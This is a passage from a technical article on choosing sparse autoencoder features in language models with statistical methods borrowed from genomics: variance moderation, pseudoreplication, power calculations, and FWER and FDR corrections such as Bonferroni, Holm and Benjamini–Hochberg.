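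Muhamed and colleagues describe DSG's settings as transferable between datasets, and it did perform well across a range of them. But the best number of features for CRISP on Llama-3.1-8B went from at most 130 to at most 400 when the subject changed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained in different ways on a range of standard tests, and found that unlearning was the test most sensitive to the SAE's architecture, sparsity and amount of training data. Switching to a new SAE will therefore probably require tuning again.

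Tuning also requires graded examples, and few unwanted behaviors have a set of 1,273 graded questions. For HarmBench, Cho and colleagues had 400 prompts. They used 108 to select features and 280 for the final test, which left 12 for validation. With 12 prompts, a single changed answer moves accuracy by about 8 points and can decide whether a feature stays. This is probably why pruning, which should have made the selection more reliable, more than doubled the variation between runs.

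## Testing each feature for a difference, as genomics tests genes

Molecular biologists choose genes from a very similar table, often with fewer samples than the 12 prompts CorrSteer had for validation. In differential expression analysis, they look for genes that are more active under one condition than another, such as in tumors than in healthy tissue. A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so the amount of a gene's RNA in a sample shows how active, or strongly "expressed", the gene was. RNA sequencing (RNA-seq) reads millions of RNA fragments from each sample and counts how many came from each gene. *limma powers differential expression analyses for RNA-sequencing and microarray studies* (Ritchie, Phipson and colleagues, 2015) explains that the analyst puts the results in a table with a row for each gene and a column for each sample, then fits the same statistical model to every row.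 Each gene gets its own test and p-value.

Genomics samples are expensive, so experiments often have few of them. Gupta (2025), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Genomics*, says that three to six per condition is common, while the genes number in the thousands or tens of thousands. An ordinary test has to estimate each gene's natural variation from those few samples and also allow for the large number of tests. *Python for gene expression* says it has "little chance for success" under these conditions. Much of the field's statistics is designed to deal with the shortage of samples.

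The parts correspond as follows.

| Genomics | Sparse features |
|---|---|
| Gene | Feature |
| Sample, such as one mouse or one patient | Prompt |
| One cell from that sample | One token in that prompt |
| Two conditions | Target set and control set |
| Expression level | Activation, pooled over the prompt |
| Total fragments read from the sample | Prompt length in tokens |

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) applied this approach to features almost unchanged. They gave GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, 300 prompts of the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. For each of 24,576 SAE features, they averaged the activation over each prompt's last three tokens and tested whether this average differed between failures and successes. After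 correcting for the number of tests, they found that 146 features differed significantly.

### Tests for a feature that is usually silent

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar z_T - \bar z_C}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T + s_C^2/n_C}}.$$

Here $\bar z$ is the feature's average over the prompts in a set, $s^2$ is its variance there, and $n$ is the number of prompts. The older Student's t-test pools the two variances into one, which works badly for sparse features because a feature that fires more often in one set nearly always varies more in that set too. The strongest feature in the GPT-2 study was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. Welch's test gave $t = 11.4$ for this feature. The pooled test would have given about 20, because the many successes where the feature was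 inactive would have lowered the pooled variance.

The t-test also needs averages that are roughly normally distributed, and the average for a feature that has fired only a few times isn't. Suppose a feature fires at equal strength on 5 of 100 target prompts and on none of 100 control prompts. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.025. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the chance of a 5–0 split directly, gives 0.059. By 10 firings the two nearly agree. Welch's test is reasonable for features with dozens of firings, but it gives p-values that are too low for the rarest features.

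The Wilcoxon rank-sum test ignores the size of the activations and uses only their order. It compares every target prompt with every control prompt and counts how often the target prompt has the higher activation, with a tie counting as half:

$$\frac{U}{n_T n_C} = P(z_T > z_C) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(z_T = z_C).$$

If the feature has no relation to the label, this is one half. Using ranks limits the influence of a few enormous activations, but with sparse features most of the comparisons are ties between two zeros. When a feature fires with the same range of strengths in both sets, the expression reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_T - p_C)$, where $p$ is the feature's prevalence, so the test only measures how often the feature fires. A feature that fires on 5% of prompts in both sets, but always more strongly on the target prompts, has a value of only 0.501, so the test will almost certainly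 miss it. The ties also shrink the true standard error. With 95% zeros, software that omits the usual correction for ties would make the standard error about 2.6 times too large and detect almost no features.

A hurdle model handles firing and strength separately. Finak, McDavid and colleagues (2015), in *MAST*, built one for single-cell RNA-seq, a newer technique that measures every cell on its own. In single cells a gene is often either clearly on or not detected at all, much like a feature. With $g_i = 1$ for target prompts and 0 for control prompts, the two parts are

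$$\operatorname{logit} P(z_i > 0) = \beta_0^D + \beta_1^D g_i, \qquad \log z_i \mid z_i > 0 \;\sim\; N(\beta_0^C + \beta_1^C g_i,\ \sigma^2).$$

The first part is a logistic regression on whether the feature fires. The second compares how strongly it fires, using only the prompts where it does. Each part yields a chi-squared statistic with one degree of freedom. Because the parts are conditionally independent, the analyst can add the two statistics and compare the sum to a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. This raises the critical value at the 5% level from 3.84 to 5.99, so the test has slightly less power when only one part differs.

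Of the tests here, this one suits sparse activations best, but it has two problems. First, a feature that never fires on control prompts, the kind an editor most wants to find, drives the logistic coefficient to infinity. Finak and colleagues keep it finite with a weak prior. The strength part then has no control activations to compare against, so the result depends on the firing part alone. Second, the sum has no sign, so a feature that fires more often but more weakly on target text can score very well. The two coefficients should be checked before anyone edits such a feature. *An evaluation of statistical differential analysis methods in single-cell RNA-seq data* compared five methods on simulated data and recommended MAST when a large share of the values are zero.

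### Counting the tokens on which a feature fires

The two best-known programs for RNA-seq model counts. They are DESeq2, which Love, Huber and Anders (2014) introduced in *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, and edgeR, whose current version Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *edgeR v4*. An activation is not a count, but the number of tokens in prompt $i$ on which a feature fires is. Call it $y_i$, and let $L_i$ be the length of the prompt. The negative binomial model is then

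$$\log \mu_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g_i + \log L_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(y_i) = \mu_i + \phi\,\mu_i^2.$$

The $\log L_i$ term adjusts for prompt length, just as in genomics it adjusts for the number of fragments in each sample. If firings were scattered at random, the variance would equal the mean $\mu_i$. The dispersion $\phi$ accounts for the extra variation between prompts.

That variation can be very large for features. A feature that fires on 20 tokens in one prompt out of ten, and on none in the others, has a mean of 2 and a variance of 36 per prompt. This gives $\phi = 8.5$, whereas Gupta uses 0.05 as a moderate value when simulating genes. Even with this dispersion, the count model fits poorly, predicting no firings in 71% of prompts when the actual figure is 90%. Count models seem better suited to features that fire here and there in most prompts, such as those for punctuation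 or syntax, than to features tied to a topic.

Running edgeR on summed activations would be a mistake, even though the latest version accepts fractional counts. The results would depend on the scale of the activations, which the SAE's training fixes more or less arbitrarily. Multiplying a feature's activations by ten multiplies its variance by a hundred, but it multiplies the first term of the variance formula by only ten.

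Gilis, Perin and colleagues (2023), in *Differential detection workflows for multi-sample single-cell RNA-seq data*, describe a method better suited to sparse features. They record only whether each cell expresses a gene, count the expressing cells for each patient, and test whether the proportion differs between groups. A plain binomial model, which assumes that cells are independent, gave far too many small p-values on data with no real differences. Allowing for extra variation between patients mostly fixed this, and versions that analyzed the counts with edgeR performed best. For genes that pass a combined test of detection and average expression, they then test the two separately to see which changed.

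Researchers disagree about how these programs behave in large samples, which matters here because a set of several hundred prompts is more like a population study than a comparison of three mice with three mice. Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, reported too many false positives from DESeq2 and edgeR in human population samples and recommended the Wilcoxon test. Hejblum and colleagues (2024), in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*, shared this concern about the two programs, but found that Wilcoxon did no better than the other alternatives once they corrected how the test data were shuffled. Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, attributed the problem to outliers and largely fixed it by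 replacing extreme values with less extreme ones. That fix is unsuitable for sparse features, because capping at the 95th percentile would turn a feature active on 3% of prompts into one that is never active.

### Borrowing variance from other features

With three samples per condition, some genes will have almost identical values by luck. Their estimated variance is then tiny, and a trivial difference gets a huge $t$. The limma package deals with this by pulling each gene's variance towards a value typical of all genes. Phipson, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Robust hyperparameter estimation protects against hypervariable genes*, set out the calculation, which amounts to a weighted average:

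$$\tilde s_g^2 = w\,s_0^2 + (1 - w)\,s_g^2, \qquad w = \frac{d_0}{d_0 + d_g}.$$

Here $s_g^2$ is the gene's own variance, with $d_g$ degrees of freedom (six samples in two groups leave four), and $s_0^2$ is the typical variance. The weight on the typical variance is $d_0$, also in degrees of freedom, which limma estimates from the data. The more alike the genes' variances are, the larger $d_0$ is and the closer each gene's estimate moves to $s_0^2$. The test statistic uses $\tilde s_g$ in place of $s_g$ and gains $d_0$ degrees of freedom.

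For example, a gene's two group averages might differ by 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.02 when 0.2 is typical. The ordinary $t$ is then 12.2, with a p-value of about 0.0003. With $d_0 = 4$, the moderated standard deviation is 0.142 and $t$ drops to 1.7, so the gene is no longer of interest.

Most of this benefit disappears for features because there are more prompts than a typical genomics experiment has samples. With 300 prompts and $d_0 = 4$, the typical variance gets just over 1% of the weight. Sparsity is also a problem, because no single variance is typical of all features. A feature that fires with strength $a$ on a share $p$ of prompts has variance $a^2p(1-p)$, so features with prevalences between 0.01% and 50% differ about 2,500-fold in variance even when they fire equally strongly. Given this spread, limma would estimate a small $d_0$ and borrow little. It can also let $s_0^2$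 follow a trend with average expression, which for features would mean borrowing from others of similar activity. This version seems more promising.

Phipson and colleagues addressed the related problem of a few genes having extreme variances, as sex-linked genes can when samples differ in sex. These outliers make limma borrow less information for every gene. Their robust version caps the extreme variances, then borrows less only for the outliers. By default it allows at most 10% of genes to be high-variance outliers, and a dictionary with many features for narrow topics could easily exceed that limit.

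Moderation does apply to the strength half of the hurdle model. If a feature fired on only six prompts, three in each set, comparing its strengths leaves four degrees of freedom, as in the six-sample experiment, even if the feature was silent on hundreds of other prompts. MAST moderates the variance in this comparison, and does so more heavily for genes that few cells express.

### Tokens are not independent observations

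Forty prompts of 200 tokens give 8,000 activations per feature, but these are not 8,000 independent samples, because tokens from one prompt share a topic, a style and an author. If the first paragraph of a prompt is about yellow fever, the second probably is too, and a disease feature that fires in one will fire in the other. In *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020) define pseudoreplication as having more data points than genuine replicates and analyzing all of them as if they were independent. They say that in some fields more than half of published experiments do this.

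The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let each token's activation have variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two tokens in the same prompt have correlation $\rho$. The sum over a prompt of $m$ tokens has $m$ variance terms of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the prompt's average:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar z) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

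The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance. With 200 tokens and $\rho = 0.1$, it is $1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$. The 8,000 tokens therefore carry as much information as 8,000 / 20.9 ≈ 383 independent ones. A token-level test understates the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{20.9} \approx 4.6$, which raises its false positive rate from the intended 5% to about 67%.

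Longer prompts hardly help. With $\rho = 0.1$, 40 prompts cannot provide more than the equivalent of 40 / 0.1 = 400 independent tokens, however long they are, and at 200 tokens each they are already close to that limit. Splitting the same 8,000 tokens among 80 prompts of 100 tokens would raise the effective number to 734.

The correlation also differs between features, so pseudoreplication changes their ranking as well as their p-values. The standard error is 1.7 times too small for a punctuation feature with $\rho = 0.01$ and 10 times too small for a topical feature with $\rho = 0.5$. A token-level test therefore ranks topical features too high, and these are the features most likely to reflect which documents happened to be in the corpus. The 1% rule and CRISP also use token counts, so a few long documents on one subject can raise a feature in their rankings.

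Single-cell genomics has the same structure, with thousands of cells from each of a few patients, and researchers there have measured the damage. Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021), in *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, simulated genes with no difference between two groups and counted how often various tests reported one at the 5% level. These are the rates with 20 individuals per group:

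| Cells per individual | Hurdle model on cells | Hurdle model with a term for each individual | Test on individual averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 69% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 250 | 82% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| 500 | 88% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Adding cells made the naive hurdle model worse, and adding individuals didn't help. Its error rates were practically unchanged with 40 individuals per group. This model is MAST in its default form. Finak and colleagues had tested MAST on random splits of one of their datasets and found no false positives, but all of those cells came from a single donor, so differences between donors could not have produced any. An SAE researcher who checks a test by randomly splitting the tokens of one long document will be falsely reassured for the same reason.

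*Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 methods on 18 real datasets in which a laboratory had measured the same kind of cells both singly and in bulk, taking the bulk result as the truth. The best six methods all summed the measurements from each animal's or person's cells before testing, which biologists call pseudobulk. Their advantage vanished when the researchers applied the same six tests to single cells, and also when they summed random groups of cells instead of cells from the same animal or person. The advantage therefore came from treating each animal or person as one replicate, not from the choice of test or the summing itself.

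They then compared mice with spinal cord injuries to healthy mice and checked some of the results with a separate staining method. The staining confirmed five of the six genes that only the pseudobulk test had picked, and three of the thirteen that only a cell-level Wilcoxon test had picked. In their simulations, most false discoveries were genes that varied a lot between individuals, the counterpart of topical features.

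Biologists still disagree about the best remedy. Zimmerman and colleagues recommend a mixed model, which keeps every cell and gives each individual its own random offset, and they consider pseudobulk too conservative. *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods* (Murphy and Skene, 2022) reran the simulations with some real differences included, and found that pseudobulk averaging within individuals detected more of them at any given rate of false positives. In their *Reply* (2022), Zimmerman, Evans and Langefeld answer that one of Murphy and Skene's measures can favor tests with very high error rates, and that in theory a mixed model is never less powerful than pseudobulk and has a small advantage when individuals contribute unequal numbers of cells. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* (2022), a separate comparison of 18 methods,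 also favors pseudobulk. Pseudobulk is also faster. Squair and colleagues' mixed models took an average of 13.5 hours per cell type, while pseudobulk took minutes.

For prompts, the simple remedy looks good enough. With $\rho = 0.1$, the variance of a 20-token prompt's average is only 39% larger than that of a 200-token prompt, so weighting them equally loses little. The prompt-by-feature table is already pseudobulk, because it pools each prompt's tokens into one number per feature.

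Prompts can be pseudoreplicates as well. Ten answers sampled from one prompt, five paraphrases of one question, or six passages from one article each form a cluster. In the GPT-2 study, the prompts came from templates with eight possible objects, such as a drink, a book or "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. The strongest feature, which automatic labels link to cryptographic keys, fires almost exclusively on that word. If we treat each prompt as independent, the association between this feature and failure has a corrected p-value below $10^{-10}$. But if the question is whether the feature accompanies failure in general, the evidence is only that one object out of eight has both the feature and a high failure rate. A feature specific to a randomly chosen object would match the object with the highest failure rate an eighth of the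 time.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds, though they did not treat the objects as clusters. The model failed on "the keys" in 75% to 93% of cases in every run, but the top feature was the same in only one of the five. The ten strongest features in the main run were almost tied, so a slightly different sample of prompts could easily reorder them.

### How many prompts a rare feature needs

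Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. For prevalence, the approximate number of prompts needed in each set is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\bigl[p_T(1-p_T) + p_C(1-p_C)\bigr]}{(p_T - p_C)^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the p-value cut-off and each $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution (1.96 for a cut-off of 0.05, and 0.84 for 80% power). The table gives $n$ for 80% power, once for a single feature and once with the cut-off divided by 16,000, the bluntest way to allow for testing a whole dictionary. The last row uses Fisher's exact test, because the formula is unreliable when one count is zero.

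| Active on control prompts | Active on target prompts | Prompts per set, one feature | Prompts per set, 16,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 760 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 91,000 |
| 0% | 1% | 800 | 2,400 |

Detecting a doubling in prevalence takes about ten times as many prompts for a feature that is ten times rarer, because the test's power depends on the number of firings. With two large sets of equal size, a feature that never fires on control prompts must fire on at least 20 target prompts to pass the stricter cut-off. In the GPT-2 study, which had 61 failures and 239 successes, 8 firings would be enough if all were on failures, because random firings would very rarely all land in the smaller group. But 8 firings is still 13% of the failures. A feature that fired only on failures, but on fewer than 8 of them, would be labeled "not significant",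 which in so small a study is very weak evidence about whether it matters.

Rare behaviors cause the same shortage. If a model misbehaves on 5% of 1,000 prompts, the comparison is 50 against 950, which is about as informative as 95 against 95. Adding control prompts barely helps, since even an unlimited supply would only raise that to the equivalent of 100 against 100. Writing more prompts that provoke the behavior helps more, and these should be separate prompts rather than repeated measurements of the same ones. In the power calculations by Zimmerman and colleagues, once a study had more than 20 individuals, measuring more than 100 cells in each added almost no power.

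### Where features differ from genes

A sequencing machine misses some RNA molecules and counts others twice. Chen and colleagues separate the variance this adds to a gene's count, which is technical, from the biological variance. Feature activations have no technical variance apart from rounding, because running the same text through the same model and SAE gives the same activation every time. A zero activation means that the feature was off, whereas a zero in single-cell data may mean that the machine missed the gene. Methods for filling in missed readings are therefore unnecessary for activations. The prompts are still a sample, though, so measuring activations on 40 prompts gives only 40 observations, however exact the measurements are.

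Prompts are also easy to collect in large numbers, which makes permutation tests practical. A permutation test shuffles the target and control labels many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. It doesn't assume that activations follow a normal or negative binomial distribution, so it can handle features with many zeros. Ritchie and colleagues leave permutation out of limma partly because genomics experiments have so few replicates. With three samples per group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1, whereas 20 prompts per group allow over 100 billion assignments. The test has to shuffle labels by prompt, or by cluster of related prompts, because shuffling them by token would reintroduce pseudoreplication.

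Using a large number of prompts also has a drawback. Two sets of texts on different subjects will differ at least slightly in almost every feature because of vocabulary, sentence length or formatting, and with enough prompts all of these differences become statistically significant. Gupta gives the same warning about very large RNA-seq datasets. Reliably detecting that a rare feature's frequency has doubled from 1% to 2% of prompts requires 8,900 prompts per set. With that many, a common feature active on 50% of control prompts and 54% of target prompts would have a p-value of about one in ten million, and would easily pass the strict cut-off unless the researcher also required a minimum difference.

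## Correcting for thousands of simultaneous tests

In a small sample, large differences also arise by chance, and testing a whole dictionary of features makes it more likely that some will. When there is no true difference, a p-value still falls below 0.05 about 5% of the time. The study of GPT-2's failures tested 24,576 features, so a cut-off of 0.05 would have selected about 1,229 of them even if none had differed between failures and successes.

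Without correction, most of the features a test selects can be false positives, even when some differences are real. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives the example of 10,000 features of which 100 truly differ. A test at the 5% significance level that finds all 100 will also select about 495 of the other 9,900, so about 83% of the 595 selected features are false positives.

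Corrections for multiple testing limit either the family-wise error rate (FWER) or the false discovery rate (FDR). The FWER is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The FDR is the expected share of false positives among the selected features, where the share is counted as zero if no features are selected.

### Four procedures

Let $m$ be the number of tests, $\alpha$ the chosen error level, and $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$ the sorted p-values. A feature is null if it does not truly differ between the two sets.

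Bonferroni's method selects every feature with a p-value of at most $\alpha/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. For 24,576 features at the 0.05 level, the cut-off is about 0.000002. The method limits the FWER because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If $N$ features are null, the FWER is at most $N\alpha/m$, which cannot exceed $\alpha$. The count $m$ has to include every feature the researcher tested. Testing 16,000 features in each of 26 layers makes 416,000 tests and requires a cut-off of about 0.00000012.

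Holm's method relaxes the cut-off after each selection. It compares $p_{(1)}$ with $\alpha/m$, $p_{(2)}$ with $\alpha/(m-1)$, $p_{(3)}$ with $\alpha/(m-2)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cut-off. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) proves that this still controls the FWER. If $N$ features are null, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ all of their p-values are above $\alpha/N$. When this happens, the method stops at the first null feature it reaches, because it has selected at most the $m-N$ other features by then, so the cut-off is at most $\alpha/N$.

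Holm's method selects every feature that Bonferroni's does, but in a large dictionary it rarely selects many more. The GPT-2 study used Holm's method, and the cut-off rose by only 0.6% over all 146 selections. Hemerik tested 279 possible predictors of house prices, and both methods selected the same 36.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the FDR. It finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

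and selects the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. The reasoning is that at any cut-off $t$, the expected number of null features that pass is at most $mt$. If $k$ features pass in total, then at most about $mt/k$ of them are false. The method uses the largest cut-off that keeps this estimate within $\alpha$.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli method, as Gupta gives it, divides every one of these cut-offs by the same number:

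$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m\,H_m}\,\alpha, \qquad H_m = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}.$$

$H_m$ is 2.9 for ten tests and 10.7 for 24,576. With the stricter cut-offs, the FDR guarantee holds regardless of how the features depend on one another.

The table shows all four methods applied to ten features at the 0.05 level. It leaves out the last four p-values (0.35, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.91), which are far above every cut-off.

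| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off | Benjamini–Yekutieli cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
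| Features selected | | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Without a correction, five features would pass. Benjamini–Hochberg drops the fifth, whose p-value of 0.028 is just above the cut-off of 0.025. Benjamini–Yekutieli selects fewer features than Bonferroni here, although Bonferroni's guarantee is stricter and also holds under any dependence between the tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli cut-off at rank $k$ is $k/H_m$ times Bonferroni's, so it is more lenient only when $k$ exceeds $H_m$, which with 24,576 features means a rank of at least 11.

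Benjamini–Hochberg uses the largest $k$ that qualifies, so it can select a feature that misses its own cut-off. Hemerik gives an example with p-values of 0.007, 0.024, 0.030 and 0.185 and cut-offs of 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.040. The third p-value meets its cut-off, so Benjamini–Hochberg selects the first three features, even though the second misses its cut-off. A method that works like Holm's would stop at the second p-value and select only the first feature.

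All four methods can return an empty list, unlike the percentile rule in Dynamic SAE Guardrails. Each would select no features at least 95% of the time when comparing two random halves of the same corpus, if its assumptions held.

### Shortlists and direct edits

FDR control suits a shortlist for further tests. If a researcher plans to ablate each of 200 selected features, an FDR of 5% means about ten wasted ablations, which is acceptable because a stricter method would miss features that truly differ. If 500 of 24,576 features truly differ and have tiny p-values, the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off is about 0.001, roughly 500 times Bonferroni's, and the list includes about 26 false positives.

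FWER control is safer when the editor will suppress every feature on the list without testing each one. Any false positives are then suppressed needlessly, and a strong negative clamp makes that mistake more harmful. But the strict cut-off also misses more of the responsible features, so FWER control suits cases where avoiding collateral damage matters more than removing the whole behavior. Under either error rate, the guarantee covers only whether a feature's activity differs between the two sets, not the effect of editing it.

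An FDR guarantee applies to the whole list, not to subsets of it. If a list of 200 features contains ten false positives and the editor picks the 20 features with the strongest activations, those 20 could include all ten. FWER control doesn't have this problem, because a list with no false positives can't have a subset that contains one.

A compromise is to allow a few false positives. The $k$-FWER is the probability of $k$ or more of them, and the simplest way to control it is to raise Bonferroni's cut-off to $k\alpha/m$. With $k = 2$, this selects three of the ten features in the example. Hemerik warns that such a guarantee is meaningless for short lists. With $k = 4$, a list of five features could easily contain three false positives, and a list of three could be entirely false.

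### Correlated features

SAE features are far from independent. The eleven San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE, for example, presumably fire on many of the same texts. Bonferroni's and Holm's guarantees hold under any dependence, but positive correlation makes both methods stricter than necessary. If a dictionary of 24,576 features consisted of groups of eight identical features, only 3,072 of the tests would be distinct, and Bonferroni's cut-off would be eight times too strict.

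The usual condition for Benjamini–Hochberg is that the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a particular sense (Ramdas, 2026, *The stable false discovery rate*). Roughly, a smaller p-value for one null feature must not make large p-values elsewhere more likely. One-sided tests on normally distributed statistics with no negative correlations satisfy this condition.

SAE features may not meet the positive-dependence condition that Benjamini–Hochberg relies on to control the false discovery rate (FDR) when tests aren't independent. In a TopK encoder, one feature can push another out of the top k, and in absorption a general feature fails to fire when a specific one does. Both can create negative correlations, and Carlson considers the dependence between features too complicated to assume any known form. Without the condition, the only guarantee is the Benjamini–Yekutieli bound,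 which at the 0.05 level with 24,576 features limits Benjamini–Hochberg's FDR to about $0.05 \times 10.7$, or 53%. The FDR probably comes near that figure only under contrived dependence, so the method is still reasonable for a shortlist.

Correlation can also make a single list unreliable even when the guarantee holds, because the FDR is the average share of false discoveries over repeated studies. In an extreme case, 50 of 1,000 features clearly differ and the other 950 are null and identical to one another. In 95% of studies, Benjamini–Hochberg at the 0.05 level returns exactly the 50 real features. In the other 5%, all 950 null features pass as well, and 95% of the list is false. The average is 4.75%, which is within the guarantee.

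Splitting a concept across many features can also let in unrelated null features. If one real concept occupies eleven features and all eleven pass, they count as eleven correct selections and raise the method's cut-off. At the 0.05 level, every 19 correct selections allow about one false selection.

### Cut-offs from shuffled labels

A permutation test can set a cut-off that accounts for correlations between features. The researcher shuffles the target and control labels among the prompts, recomputes the test statistic for every feature, and records only the largest. After perhaps 1,000 shuffles, the 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the cut-off for the real statistics. If no feature differs between target and control prompts, the real labels are equivalent to a random shuffle, so the largest real statistic exceeds the cut-off only about 5% of the time. This controls the family-wise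 error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false positive. Recording the $k$-th largest statistic instead controls the $k$-FWER, the probability of at least $k$ false positives.

Each shuffle leaves the rows of the prompt-by-feature table intact, so features that fire together in the real data also fire together in the shuffled data. Eight identical copies of a feature therefore raise the maximum no more than one copy would, and the cut-off is no stricter than necessary. Hemerik recommends this kind of method over Bonferroni's when the p-values are positively dependent. It also takes little compute, because for a difference in averages, 1,000 shuffles of 300 prompts amount to one matrix multiplication, even with 24,576 features.

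Calculating a separate permutation p-value for each feature works less well in a large dictionary, because the smallest possible p-value with $B$ shuffles is $1/(B+1)$. Meeting the Bonferroni cut-off for 24,576 features would take almost 500,000 shuffles. With 1,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, so Benjamini–Hochberg at the 0.05 level would select either at least 246 features or none. It would miss a real difference confined to 20 features, however strong that difference was.

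### Filtering before testing

Removing features that have little chance of reaching significance before testing lowers the number of tests, $m$, and so relaxes the cut-off. This is valid if the filter does not use the target and control labels. For example, a researcher can drop every feature active on fewer than ten prompts, target and control combined. Shuffling the labels would not change which features pass, so a null feature that passes is no more likely to show a difference than it was before filtering.

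Such a filter may not lose any detections. In the GPT-2 study, for example, a feature that fired fewer than 8 times could not pass a cut-off corrected for 16,000 tests. Reducing 16,000 features to 2,000 makes Bonferroni's cut-off eight times more lenient, but it reduces the number of prompts needed to detect a given difference in prevalence by only about 16%.

Filtering features on the difference itself and then testing them on the same prompts is invalid. Suppose that all 24,576 features are null and independent, and a researcher keeps the 500 with the most significant differences. These will have p-values up to about 0.02. If the researcher then applies Benjamini–Hochberg at the 0.05 level as if there had been only 500 tests, it will select all 500, because even the largest p-value is below 0.05. Bonferroni's cut-off would be 0.0001, and the chance of at least one false positive would be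 91% instead of the intended 5%.

The 1% rule has a milder form of this fault because it filters on the control set alone. A feature that is active on 1% of prompts in both sets has about a 5% chance of being inactive on all 300 control prompts. A filter for features that are never active on control prompts would keep it only in those cases, when the comparison with the target set is misleading. Filtering on half of the prompts and testing on the other half avoids the problem but leaves fewer prompts for the test.

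Trying several filters and reporting the best result is another way to use the labels. Ramdas points out that choosing the smallest of several valid p-values is generally invalid, and proposes fixing a set of analyses in advance and combining their results. Each feature $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b\,:\,i \in r_b} \frac{1}{|r_b|},$$

where $B$ is the number of analyses, $r_b$ is the set of features that analysis $b$ selects, and the sum covers only the analyses that selected feature $i$. If every analysis selects something, the weights are rescaled so that the largest is 1. Dividing by the length of each list stops the longest lists from dominating the result. The expected share of weight on null features then equals the average FDR of the separate analyses, even though they all use the same data.

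Ramdas ran 120 analyses of 7,129 gene measurements from 38 leukemia patients, varying the treatment of weak measurements, the test statistic and the share of patients included. All used Benjamini–Hochberg at the 0.10 level, but the number of measurements selected ranged from 178 to 951. Only 66 measurements were selected in every analysis, while 2,408 were selected in some but not all. In a separate group of 34 patients, the same kind of test confirmed 51.3% of the measurements with weights above 0.75 and 5.5% of those with weights of 0.25 or less.

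Corrected lists of SAE features could vary just as much with the pooling rule or the sample of prompts, as the changing top feature in the GPT-2 study suggests. A researcher could vary these choices in the same way and prioritize the features that keep appearing.

### Allowing a few false positives

Carlson applies $k$-FWER control to SAE features to compare collections of texts, such as survey answers from people who did and did not read a certain article. The method pools tokens with the any-activation rule, so each feature becomes a yes-or-no variable. Carlson discards activation strength because its meaning is not well understood. The method also removes features that never fire in the dataset, a filter that does not use the labels.

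For each remaining feature, the method estimates the difference in prevalence between the groups, adjusting for other variables if necessary, and tests whether it is zero. The cut-off comes from a bootstrap, which simulates the random error in all the estimates together:

$$S^B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i\,\hat\psi_i.$$

Here $\hat\psi_i$ lists text $i$'s estimated contributions to the error in each feature's estimate, and $\xi_i$ is a standard normal random number. The same random number multiplies the whole list for a text, so the simulated errors have the same correlations between features as the real data. The researcher records the $k$-th largest absolute value in each simulation and uses the 95th percentile of these values as the cut-off. If at least $k$ features pass, the method recalculates the cut-off using the features already selected, and may then select more.

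Carlson reanalyzed the written answers from several published economics experiments, using an SAE for a Gemma model.

| Experiment | Texts | Features tested | Selected with $k = 1$ | Selected with $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Reading a newspaper article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
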